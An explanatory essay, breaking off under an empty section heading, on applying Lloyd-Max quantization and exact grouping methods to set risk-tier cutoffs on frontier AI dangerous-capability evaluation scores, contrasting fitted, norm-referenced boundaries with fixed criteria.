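# Choosing risk-tier boundaries for dangerous-capability scores: Lloyd-Max quantization and the information lost at fixed cutoffs

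## From a test score to a risk label

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Many of these tests produce a score on a continuous scale. The companies weigh the scores with other evidence and give each model one of a few ordered labels, such as "High" or "Critical". The label determines which safeguards the model needs before release or, at the top of the scale, before development can continue. Each label is a tier, and the score that separates two adjacent tiers is a cutoff, or boundary.

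Reducing a continuous quantity to a few levels is an old problem in signal engineering, called quantization. Its classical solution, the Lloyd-Max quantizer, gives a precise rule for placing the boundaries between levels, so it is a natural candidate for setting AI risk tiers. Whether it suits them depends on what the scores mean and what the boundaries are for.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory series from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. This kind of evaluation measures ability, which matters even in a model with no harmful tendencies of its own because the model can still give a malicious user competent help.

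Biology is a typical case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, describes tests that follow the making of a biological weapon through five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts in the field wrote the questions, some of which are about troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that answers 48 out of 100 questions correctly scores 48%. Other evaluations count how many hacking exercises a model completes. Still others compare a model's results with those of earlier models, which *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists as a common type of assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already assessed, the developer has some reason to think it no riskier. This comparison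 ranks the two models without a fixed cutoff.

A test score is evidence of a model's capability, but it can be too low if the model refuses to answer or the testers give it poor tools. A determined attacker could then get more out of the model than the testers did. Developers therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. OpenAI tests with the strongest available settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and its best scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It still treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because better techniques may appear later.

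### The chain from score to safeguard

A developer makes two inferences and a decision to get from a test score to a safeguard. The developer first infers a capability from the score. The 48% on laboratory questions, for example, may mean that the model can help someone with little training rescue a failed experiment. The developer then infers the risk from that capability. This risk depends heavily on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to build a weapon, whether they have a laboratory and materials, and whether they could find the same help elsewhere. Finally, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards would reduce it to that level. An error at any step affects the choice of safeguard, so even a perfectly measured score can lead to the wrong one if the developer misjudges how the capability affects the risk.

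*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this arrangement with practice in older industries, where regulators often set limits on risk itself, meaning the combined likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The two British cutoffs divide a continuous scale of risk into three tiers.

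AI developers cannot simply adopt a precise limit on risk, because estimates of the risk from an AI model are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues recommend settling on acceptable risk levels, using them to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They consider capability a better proxy for risk than the computing power used in training, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

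The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common type of threshold, but describes capabilities as only an indirect proxy for risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies and places capability thresholds first among the elements those policies share.

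Three of these schemes recur throughout what follows.

- OpenAI uses "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which call for safeguards before release, and "Critical" for capabilities that open a qualitatively new route, which call for safeguards during development too.
- Google DeepMind works with Critical Capability Levels, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as the levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
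- Anthropic pairs capability thresholds with mitigations in a table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026); one of the thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

All three attach their labels mainly to what a model can do. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a tier slightly differently, as a category of expected harm that fixes the mitigations in advance. Expected harm depends partly on who has access to the model and how strong the other defences are. A capability tier leaves those factors to be considered later, when safeguards are chosen, so two models with the same label can present quite different risks.

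*Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI had applied its top risk label, Critical, for the first time, to the cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the rules behind the label.

### Thresholds in words and cutoffs in numbers

The word "threshold" can mean two things in this field, and they are easy to confuse. A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and it doesn't include a test score. A numerical cutoff is a level of performance on one particular test, such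 as 50% of the questions in a set. When someone reports that a model "crossed the threshold", they may mean that it has the described ability, or only that it reached a particular score on one test.

OpenAI distinguishes the two by calling the numerical kind an indicative threshold, a level of performance chosen in advance to indicate that a model *may* have reached the capability threshold. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour) or laboratory studies. It makes this decision by judging all the evidence, including the test scores and how sound the tests were.

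The evidence can also be lopsided. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, notes that failing some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but passing them does not establish it. Similarly, someone who fails a written surgery exam after an honest attempt is very unlikely to be a competent surgeon, but someone who passes may never have performed an operation.

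Google DeepMind's equivalent is the alert threshold, a warning level set below the Critical Capability Level. Crossing it signals that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment, so there has to be a buffer between the two. An alert threshold may also draw on expert opinion and need not be a test score. Anthropic relies even less on fixed numbers and states that it cannot currently specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

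Some capability thresholds contain numbers. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. The factor of five is part of the description of the ability, not a test score, and the company still has to find evidence that bears on it.

Verbal thresholds can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and noted that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A numerical cutoff is exact, but only about performance on the test. It can stop being useful when the questions become too easy for models, even though the ability described in words remains just as dangerous. Several tests, each with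 its own cutoff, may also bear on a single capability threshold and give conflicting results. Quantization theory applies directly to numerical cutoffs, but it applies to verbal thresholds only so far as somebody can connect the words to a position on a scale.

### Rounding, school grades and what they discard

A quantizer is a rule that divides a continuous scale into intervals and gives each interval one representative value. For example, rounding to the nearest centimetre turns every length from 3.5 up to 4.5 centimetres into 4, and anyone who sees only the 4 cannot tell whether the original was 3.6 or 4.4. School grades work the same way with wider intervals. If marks from 80 to 89 earn a B, pupils with 80 and 89 get the same grade, while a pupil with 79 gets a lower one despite being only one mark below 80.

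The rule sorts each value into an interval, then uses one value to represent everything in that interval. If a reader takes every B to mean 85, the guess is exact for a pupil who scored 85 and four marks too low for a pupil who scored 89. The average of such errors, usually after squaring them, is the distortion. The Lloyd-Max quantizer minimizes the average squared error for a given number of levels and distribution of values.

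Risk labels only partly resemble quantization. They sort scores into intervals, but a label such as "High" is attached to a set of safeguards instead of a representative score. A bad match therefore leaves a model unprotected or delays it needlessly, and the distance in percentage points between the model's score and the middle of its interval measures neither harm.

Turning a test score into a risk label requires deciding where the boundaries go and how much information can be lost by keeping only the label. With a cutoff at 50%, models that score 51% and 95% share a label, while a model that scores 49% gets a different one. The label discards much of the information in the score, but this may do no practical damage if the models at 51% and 95% need the same safeguards and the one at 49% can do without them. Decision loss measures the practical damage as how much worse the expected outcome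 is when safeguards are chosen from the label instead of the full score. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the evaluation results themselves, so this kind of loss arises mainly where a later rule or reader has only the label.

### Three jobs for a boundary

The right place for a boundary depends on its purpose, which might be to describe the scores accurately, to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, or to trigger the right action. These purposes can lead to very different boundaries. Suppose ten models take a test, and seven score close to 25% while the other three score 71%, 75% and 79%. Suppose also that a model becomes able to help a novice build a weapon at a level of ability that corresponds to a score of 77%.

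The least-squares rule for describing these scores with two levels puts the boundary at 50%, halfway between the centres of the lower and upper groups. This calculation uses no information about weapons. Separating dangerous models from harmless ones requires a boundary at 77%, where the danger begins. That boundary splits the upper group and leaves only one model above it, so the two levels describe the ten scores poorly.

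When the label triggers safeguards, the choice of boundary also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the test had no error and the danger began sharply at 77%, the developer could use 77% here as well. But real scores have error, and leaving a dangerous model unprotected may be far worse than protecting a harmless one. The developer then has reason to lower the boundary, perhaps to 68%, so that all three of the upper models get safeguards. A new model that scored 60% would receive the higher label only under the boundary chosen for description.

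The developers' rules fit this last purpose best. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes much more sense as a choice between two unequal mistakes than as a description of the models. Google also considers the drawbacks of too much caution, since it wants mitigations to be proportionate to a model's expected impact and to balance safety with innovation. Where to place a boundary also depends on the action it triggers. Reaching one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds triggers a closer analysis and a response plan, but not necessarily the full set of mitigations. A closer analysis is much less of a burden than holding back a product, which is a reason to place its boundary lower.

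## How the Lloyd-Max quantizer places its boundaries

The Lloyd-Max quantizer solves the descriptive version of the boundary problem. Its least-squares rule put the boundary at 50% for the ten models above.

### Origins in telephony and survey sampling

Stuart Lloyd of Bell Laboratories worked on the problem of choosing ranges for pulse-code modulation, a method of sending speech over a telephone line as digits. The sender measures the signal's voltage about 8,000 times a second and transmits only a label for the range each measurement falls in. The receiver stores one voltage for each label and uses it in place of the original. More ranges give a more faithful signal but need more digits. For a given number of ranges, Lloyd looked for the ranges and stored voltages that minimize the average squared difference between the original and stored voltages.

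Lloyd circulated a draft inside Bell Laboratories in July 1957 and presented part of it at a statistics meeting that September, but did not publish it until 1982, as *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*. In that paper, he attributed the delay mainly to unfinished numerical tables. Joel Max of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory independently found the same conditions and published them in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (1960), with tables for the normal distribution with up to 36 levels.

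Statisticians had reached closely related results earlier. In their history of the subject, *Quantization* (1998), Gray and Neuhoff credit Łukaszewicz and Steinhaus with deriving the conditions in 1955 while studying go/no-go gauges, which sort manufactured parts by size. They also cite Tore Dalenius's work in 1950 and 1951 on grouping normally distributed data.

Dalenius studied how to divide a population into strata, groups that a survey statistician samples separately. *Choosing the stratification boundaries* (Horgan, 2010) traces the search for the best boundaries to equations that Dalenius published in 1950. This problem is closest to quantization when the statistician samples each stratum in proportion to its size. The uncertainty in the estimated population average then depends on how much members differ from their stratum's mean, which is the same quantity as Lloyd's squared error.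 *A comparison of approximately optimal stratification given proportional allocation with other methods* (Thomsen) states the resulting rule, that each boundary lies halfway between the means of the strata on either side, and credits it to Dalenius's work of 1957 and 1959.

### Two conditions for the least squared error

Let f(x) be the probability density of the scores, the curve whose area over any range is the probability that a score falls in that range. A quantizer with N levels has N − 1 boundaries, b₁, b₂ and so on in increasing order, and N representative values, r₁, r₂ and so on. The i-th interval runs from bᵢ₋₁ to bᵢ. The lowest interval has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The mean squared error is

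D = ∑ᵢ ∫ (x − rᵢ)² f(x) dx,

where the i-th integral covers the i-th interval. Each term adds up the squared distance between the scores in one interval and that interval's representative, weighted by how common those scores are.

To find the best position for a boundary, hold the representatives still and raise bᵢ by a tiny amount. Scores in the thin slice just above the old boundary move from the upper interval to the lower one. Each had a squared error of (bᵢ − rᵢ₊₁)² and now has one of (bᵢ − rᵢ)². The rate at which D changes is therefore

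∂D/∂bᵢ = f(bᵢ) × ( (bᵢ − rᵢ)² − (bᵢ − rᵢ₊₁)² ).

At a minimum this rate is zero. As long as some scores occur near the boundary, so that f(bᵢ) is positive, the two squared distances must be equal. The boundary lies between the two representatives, so it has to be their midpoint:

bᵢ = (rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁) / 2.

Now hold the boundaries still and vary a representative. Setting its derivative to zero gives

∂D/∂rᵢ = −2 ∫ (x − rᵢ) f(x) dx = 0, so rᵢ = ∫ x f(x) dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

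with all the integrals taken over the i-th interval. The right-hand side is the mean of the scores in that interval.

These are the midpoint condition and the mean condition, and every quantizer that minimizes squared error satisfies both. The density cancels out of the midpoint condition, so a boundary doesn't need to fall in a gap between groups of scores or at any other special point on the density curve. The distribution affects the boundaries only through the interval means.

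Max differentiated D, as above, but Lloyd argued more directly. If the representatives are fixed, assigning every score to its nearest representative minimizes the error, so each boundary lies midway between two adjacent representatives. If the intervals are fixed, the mean squared distance from any value r to the scores in an interval equals their variance plus (mean − r)². The variance doesn't depend on r, so the best representative is the mean.

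Lloyd's argument also implies that when each representative is the mean of its interval, the error D equals the variance of the original scores minus the variance of the representatives. Minimizing D therefore means choosing intervals whose means are as spread out as possible, weighting each mean by the number of scores in its interval.

Max's derivation also covers measures other than squared error. The midpoint condition still holds for any measure that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it, but the best representative can change. With absolute error, for example, it is the median of the interval. All these measures treat overestimates and underestimates equally, so none of them suits choosing safeguards, where the two mistakes are not equally serious.

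### Lloyd's alternating procedure

The two conditions are circular because the boundaries depend on the representatives, which in turn depend on the boundaries. Lloyd's "Method I" therefore satisfies one condition at a time. It starts with any set of boundaries that leaves some scores in every interval and sets each representative to the mean of its interval. It then moves each boundary to the midpoint between its neighbouring representatives, recalculates the means, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

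For example, suppose a three-level quantizer for the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, starts with boundaries at −1 and 1. The values above 1 have a mean of 1.525, those below −1 have a mean of −1.525, and those in the middle have a mean of 0. With these means as representatives, the mean squared error is 0.262. The midpoints between neighboring representatives, −0.763 and 0.763, become the new boundaries. The mean of the upper interval then falls to 1.338 and the error to 0.202. Two more rounds bring the upper boundary to 0.669 and then 0.634, with errors of 0.192 and 0.190. The boundary eventually settles at 0.612.

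The error never rises during this procedure. Recalculating a mean cannot increase it, because the mean gives the smallest error of any representative for a fixed interval. Moving a boundary to the midpoint cannot increase it either, because every score that changes interval moves to a representative at least as close as its old one. Since the error also cannot fall below zero, it must approach a limit. This argument doesn't show that the limit is the smallest error possible.

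In the example, the error barely changes over the last few rounds because it is almost flat near the best boundary position. A boundary at 0.669 is more than 9% above that position but increases the error by less than 1%. Quite different boundaries can therefore describe a distribution about equally well.

Lloyd also described a "Method II", which Max rediscovered. It begins with a guess for the lowest representative. The mean condition then determines the first boundary, since only one upper limit gives the lowest interval that mean. The midpoint condition determines the second representative, and so on up the scale. If the last representative isn't the mean of the last interval, the guess was wrong and the calculation starts again with a new guess. Max ran this search on an IBM 709 computer to produce the tables.

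### The results for a normal distribution

With two levels, the solution can be calculated by hand. The distribution is symmetric, so the boundary is 0. The mean of the upper half is √(2/π), about 0.798, and the mean of the lower half is about −0.798. The variance of these two representatives is 2/π, and subtracting it from the total variance of 1 leaves an error of 0.363. Max noted that three or more levels require numerical estimation. The values below come from Max's and Lloyd's tables, except for the last column, which is calculated from the boundaries.

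| Levels | Boundaries | Representative values | Mean squared error | Share of values in the top interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | ±0.798 | 0.3634 | 50% |
| 3 | ±0.612 | 0, ±1.224 | 0.1902 | 27% |
| 4 | 0, ±0.982 | ±0.453, ±1.510 | 0.1175 | 16% |

These figures apply to any normal distribution after a change of units. If a population of models has roughly normal scores on a test, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the boundary between two levels is at 50%. The boundaries for three levels are about 41% and 59%, and those for four levels are about 35%, 50% and 65%. The mean squared errors scale by 15 squared, and their square roots give typical errors of 9.0 percentage points for two levels, 6.5 for three and 5.1 for four.

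As levels are added, the boundaries spread outwards to cover the tails, so fewer models fall in the top interval. In this population, a model would need a score of about 59% to reach the top level when there are three levels and about 65% when there are four, even though the models' abilities and any danger they pose are the same in both cases.

Max also calculated the best quantizer with equally spaced levels, which is easier to build. For a normal distribution, it is identical to the Lloyd-Max quantizer with two or three levels. With four levels, its error is 0.1188, only about 1% above the minimum. The gap becomes substantial only with many levels. With 36, the error is 0.00284 for equal spacing and 0.00199 for Lloyd-Max. Risk tiers use few levels, so evenly spaced cutoffs describe bell-shaped scores almost as well as the optimal ones do, if their spacing suits the spread of the scores.

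### Boundaries that are stable but not the best

The midpoint and mean conditions are necessary for the least error, but not sufficient. Suppose two levels must represent three models with scores of 0, 10 and 21, and the procedure starts with a boundary at 5. The lower interval contains only the 0, so its representative is 0. The upper interval contains 10 and 21, so its representative is their mean, 15.5. The boundary then moves to 7.75, the midpoint between 0 and 15.5. Every model stays in the same interval, so the procedure stops. The two upper models are each 5.5 from their representative, so the total squared error is 2 × 5.5², or 60.5. A boundary at 13 would group 0 with 10 instead and reduce the error to 50.

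Starting at 15 gives a different boundary. The lower interval contains 0 and 10, with a mean of 5, and the upper interval contains only 21. The midpoint between 5 and 21 is 13. Moving the boundary there again leaves every model in the same interval, so the procedure stops, with a total squared error of 2 × 5², or 50. The boundaries at 7.75 and 13 both satisfy the two conditions, but the error at 7.75 is 21% higher. Someone who ran the procedure only once, from a low starting point, would not see that a better boundary existed.

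The best grouping also depends on the scale of measurement. Taking the square root of each score gives 0, 3.16 and 4.58, which keeps the models in the same order. But grouping the lower two models now gives a total squared error of 5.0, while grouping the upper two gives only 1.0. The best boundary therefore separates the model at 0 from the other two, whereas on the original scale it separated the highest-scoring model. Squared error depends on the distances between scores, and equal distances in percentage points need not mean equal differences in ability.

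In one of Lloyd's two counterexamples with continuous distributions, the values form two blocks separated by a gap. The quantizer can assign one level to the left block and the rest to the right, or two to the left, and so on. Within each block, the assigned levels divide the values evenly. If the gap is wide enough, every one of these divisions satisfies both conditions. A quantizer with N levels therefore has at least N − 1 local minima, meaning arrangements that no small adjustment can improve, and finding the best one requires comparing their errors.

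The other counterexample, which Lloyd credited to J. L. Kelly Jr. of Bell Laboratories, does not depend on a gap. In a version using test scores, 10% of models are spread evenly between 0 and 50 and the other 90% between 50 and 100. A boundary at 50, with representatives at 25 and 75, satisfies both conditions and has a mean squared error of 208. A boundary at 66.7, with representatives at 50 and 83.3, also satisfies them and has an error of 167. If Lloyd's procedure starts below 50, it approaches 50 and stays there, even though raising the boundary slightly and recalculating the means would reduce the error.

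The boundary at 50 is a saddle point. Moving the boundary alone, or the representatives alone, does not reduce the error, but moving them together can. Gray and Neuhoff describe Lloyd's conditions as sufficient for a local optimum, but Kelly's example contradicts this. Lloyd's own paper is more reliable on this point. The conditions identify the candidates, but choosing among them still requires comparing their errors.

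### When there is only one solution

P. E. Fleischer proved in 1964 that only one quantizer satisfies both conditions if the density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density, plotted against the score, never curves upwards. That quantizer gives the true minimum error, and Lloyd's procedure finds it from any reasonable start.

The normal distribution qualifies because the logarithm of its density is a constant minus x²/2, a parabola that curves downwards everywhere. Gersho pointed out in a 1977 tutorial on quantization that Max's values for the normal distribution are therefore unique and optimal. Schniter (1999) adds in his lecture notes that the uniform distribution also qualifies, as does the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal.

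Trushkin (1982) and Kieffer (1983) published further existence and uniqueness results for log-concave densities. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) uses them to show that a symmetric log-concave distribution has exactly one three-level quantizer that satisfies the conditions. According to the literature review in *Novel Near-Optimal Scalar Quantizers with Exponential Decay Rate and Global Convergence* (2018), if the density is log-concave and the error measure is convex, as squared error is, the distance from the solution shrinks exponentially as the Lloyd-Max procedure repeats.

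A log-concave density can have only one peak, so the guarantee of a single solution doesn't cover a population of models that forms two clusters, such as an older generation with low scores and a newer one with high scores. A density with only one peak can also fail to be log-concave. Kelly's distribution has no second cluster, but its density jumps from a low level to a high one at 50, and a log-concave density cannot jump in the middle of its range. As Gersho noted, some densities that are not log-concave still have only one optimal quantizer.

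The guarantee applies to a known density, but a developer has a list of scores. Even a small sample from a normal population can have several stable boundaries, and 0, 10 and 21 could easily be such a sample. The developer can fit a smooth log-concave curve to the scores and quantize that, which gives a unique answer that depends on the choice of curve. Alternatively, the developer can find the best grouping of the scores themselves exactly.

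### An exact method for a finite list of scores

In the best division of a list of scores, each tier contains the scores closest to its representative, so every tier is an unbroken run of the sorted scores. There are only 3,654 ways to divide thirty models into four tiers like this, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

Longer lists need a more efficient method. A thousand scores have about 166 million possible divisions into four groups. Dynamic programming avoids checking each one by solving small versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. Let C(j, m) be the total squared error when one group contains the j-th to the m-th scores and its representative is their mean. Let Eₖ(m) be the smallest total squared error for dividing the first m scores into k groups. If the last group starts at the j-th score, the best arrangement of everything before it has an error of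 Eₖ₋₁(j − 1). The smallest total is therefore

Eₖ(m) = the minimum over j of Eₖ₋₁(j − 1) + C(j, m).

For the scores 0, 10 and 21 with two groups, the last group can start at 10 or at 21. Starting it at 10 gives a total squared error of 0 + 60.5, and starting it at 21 gives 50 + 0, so E₂(3) is the smaller total, 50. Because the method compares both stable solutions, it cannot get stuck at the worse one.

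The same method works when a fourth model scores 24 and three groups are allowed. If the last group contains only the 24, the first three scores must form two groups, and the smallest error for that is 50, which is already in the table. If the last group contains 21 and 24, its error is 4.5, and the 0 and the 10 can each have a group to themselves with no error. The smallest total error is therefore 4.5. For a thousand scores and four groups, this method needs about a million comparisons instead of checking all 166 million ways to divide the scores.

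Walter Fisher studied the same grouping problem in statistics in 1958. In signal engineering, *Optimal quantization by matrix searching* (Wu, 1991) credits the dynamic-programming algorithm to James Bruce's 1964 MIT thesis. MIT's electronics laboratory issued a report by Bruce, *Optimum quantization*, in 1965.

An exact grouping does not determine a single cutoff. Any boundary between 10 and 21 puts the three original models into the same two groups, with the same squared error of 50. The midpoint condition selects 13, which is equally far from the representatives 5 and 21, while the middle of the empty gap is 15.5. A new model with a score of 14 would get the upper label with a cutoff of 13 and the lower label with a cutoff of 15.5, and the squared error of the original three models cannot be used to choose between them.

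### The approximation for many levels

Before Lloyd's work, engineers had a formula for quantizers with many levels. W. R. Bennett published the main part of it in 1948, and Panter and Dite derived the best spacing in 1951. The formula is much simpler than the exact conditions, so it is a tempting shortcut for placing tiers.

If an interval is narrow, the density is nearly constant across it and the values lie evenly on both sides of the midpoint. The mean squared distance from the midpoint is then w²/12, where w is the width of the interval. Let g(x) describe how densely the levels are packed near x, as a share of all N levels per unit of score. Intervals near x have a width of about 1/(N g(x)), so adding up their errors gives

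D ≈ (1 / 12N²) ∫ f(x) / g(x)² dx.

The total area under g is 1, because the shares of all the levels must add up to one. Packing levels more tightly in one place therefore means spacing them out elsewhere. At the best arrangement, a small shift of levels from one place to another brings no gain. The derivative of f/g² with respect to g is −2f/g³, so f/g³ must be the same everywhere, and g must be proportional to the cube root of f. Putting this back into the formula gives

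D ≈ (∫ ∛f(x) dx)³ / 12N².

Where scores are eight times as common, boundaries should be only twice as dense. This spacing is a compromise between equal intervals, which ignore how common the scores are, and groups with equal numbers of scores, which would make the boundaries eight times as dense there. Thomsen derives the same shortcut for survey strata, which is to add up the cube root of the density along the scale and divide the total into equal parts.

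For the standard normal distribution, the formula gives an error of about 2.72/N². The table compares this with the exact errors Max calculated.

| Levels | Exact error | 2.72/N² | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3634 | 0.680 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.1902 | 0.302 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.1175 | 0.170 | 45% |
| 8 | 0.0345 | 0.0425 | 23% |
| 16 | 0.0095 | 0.0106 | 12% |
| 36 | 0.00199 | 0.00210 | 6% |

The approximation is poor at two to four levels because its main assumption, that the density is roughly constant within each interval, fails there. With four levels, two of the intervals extend to infinity, and in the other two the density falls by more than a third between the centre of the distribution and the outer boundary. For a single level, the formula gives an error of 2.72, although representing every value by the mean gives an error of 1.

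The errors in the boundaries themselves are smaller. The cube root of a normal density has the shape of a normal curve √3 times as wide. Lloyd calculated that dividing the area under that curve into four equal parts puts the outer boundaries at ±1.168, compared with the exact ±0.982. Adjusting the outermost limit separately improves accuracy. Gersho reports that a version of the method with this adjustment places every boundary within 3% of its correct position with as few as six levels.

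A four-level quantizer that uses the uncorrected boundaries and represents each interval by its mean has an actual error of 0.124. This is only 6% above the minimum and far below the 0.170 that the formula predicts, because the error changes little near the best boundaries. The effect on the labels is larger, since the top interval holds 16% of the population with the exact boundaries and 12% with the uncorrected ones. About a quarter of the models that would have received the top label therefore receive the one below it.

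## What happens when boundaries are fitted to existing models' scores

The exact method for a finite list needs only the scores, so a developer or regulator could run it on every model that has taken a given test. No published scheme sets AI risk tiers this way, either with the Lloyd-Max quantizer or with its close relatives, k-means (which extends the same least-squares grouping to several scores at once) and natural breaks (the version map-makers use). The consequences described here therefore come from established theory and an invented example.

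### Ten models, then fifteen

Suppose ten models score 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 40, 44, 48, 70 and 74 on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a regulator wants two tiers. The split with the lowest total squared error puts the five lowest scores in one tier and the five highest in the other. The lower tier has a mean of 14 and a squared error of 40. The upper tier has a mean of 55.2 and a squared error of 980.8, because it includes both the models in the forties and the pair in the seventies. The total is 1,020.8, and the boundary lies at the midpoint of the two means, 34.6.

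Five newer models then score 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88. The table gives the midpoint and total squared error for each of the four relevant splits, before and after adding these models.

| Highest score in the lower tier | Midpoint, ten models | Squared error, ten models | Midpoint, fifteen models | Squared error, fifteen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 34.6 | 1,020.8 | 41.8 | 3,134.4 |
| 40 | 38.7 | 1,295.3 | 45.6 | 2,724.2 |
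| 44 | 43.0 | 1,560.0 | 49.3 | 2,350.0 |
| 48 | 48.6 | 1,767.5 | 52.9 | 2,013.2 |

With fifteen models, the last split is the best and the boundary moves to 52.9. The models that scored 40, 44 and 48 drop to the lower tier, although nobody has retrained or retested them.

Running Lloyd's procedure from the old boundary shows how this happens. The new scores, none of which is near the old boundary, raise the upper tier's mean from 55.2 to 69.6. This raises the midpoint between the two tiers' means to 41.8, so the model at 40 joins the lower tier. Moving that model raises both means, which raises the midpoint to 45.6, past the model at 44. The next round moves the midpoint to 49.3, past the model at 48, and the round after that moves it to 52.9, where it stays.

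The problem arises partly because the regulator asked for two tiers when the scores form three clusters. With three tiers, the best boundaries for the ten original models are 29 and 58. Adding the five new models raises the upper boundary to 62.3 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so all ten original models keep their labels. Even then, a model that scored 60 would have received the top label before the new models were added and the middle one afterwards.

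### Grading on a curve

A teacher who grades on a curve might give an A to the best fifth of the class, so a pupil's grade depends on who else sat the exam. Educational testers call this a norm-referenced standard. A criterion-referenced standard instead compares each person with a fixed description of what they should know or be able to do. The American Board of Radiology's *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard* gives the example of a 72% pass mark set before the exam. Everyone who reaches it passes, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

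A boundary fitted to a population of models is norm-referenced because it depends on the other models' scores. Unlike a percentile rule, it doesn't fix the share of models in each tier.

ASCD's *Criterion Referenced Measurement Half a Century Wasted* accepts that norm-referenced scores can identify which pupils in a school would benefit most from extra support. They are much less useful for deciding how to teach those pupils. Similarly, a regulator with enough staff to inspect five models might sensibly start with the five highest scores, but the safeguards each one needs depend on what it can do. If the model at 44 could help a novice rescue a failed experiment before the newer models appeared, it can still do so now.

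A reasonable argument for letting the standard move is that an old model adds less risk once much better ones are freely available, because an attacker then gains little from it. This depends on who can access the newer models and how well their developers protect them. If all five newcomers have strong safeguards and the model scoring 44 has lost its own, the old model may become the attacker's best option. The squared error is 2,013.2 whether or not these safeguards are in place. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids the problem by measuring assistance against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't rise as models improve.

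European law comes closest to a norm-referenced tier. The EU's AI Act places extra risk-management duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests how to turn this definition into a number. Its worked example adds up a model's results on four tests, weighted by 3.27 for science (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for coding (HumanEval), and then subtracts 5.25. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures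 the most variation among a set of models, here a little over thirty. The cutoff is the score of a reference model that the authorities choose, and it is 0.99 if they choose GPT-4o.

A person picks the reference model, so this is not least-squares clustering, but the cutoff would still move as the field advances. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating it every six months so that it keeps separating the most advanced models from the rest, and they accept that some models would then lose the classification. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, objects that Article 3(64), taken alone, would cover any of the most advanced models, even one that posed no systemic risk. It concludes that high-impact capabilities must be necessary for the classification but not sufficient. If they are necessary, a model that stays just as dangerous can leave the class when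 enough newer models overtake it.

Boundaries can instead be criterion-referenced, meaning they are based on fixed criteria rather than on other models' scores. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* plots a model's success rate against task difficulty and finds the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Releasing another model doesn't change the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also states its criteria in advance. It rates a system on four axes, one of them capability, and assigns the highest tier that any axis indicates.

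Experts seem to want capability thresholds to be based on threat models, meaning accounts of how a capability could lead to harm, and to be updated frequently. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing thresholds on threat models averaged 1.05, and making them "future-proof", which the survey took to mean frequently updated, averaged 1.47. The two are compatible if the updates respond to new evidence about harm, which a new top score on a leaderboard does not provide.

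### How many scores it takes

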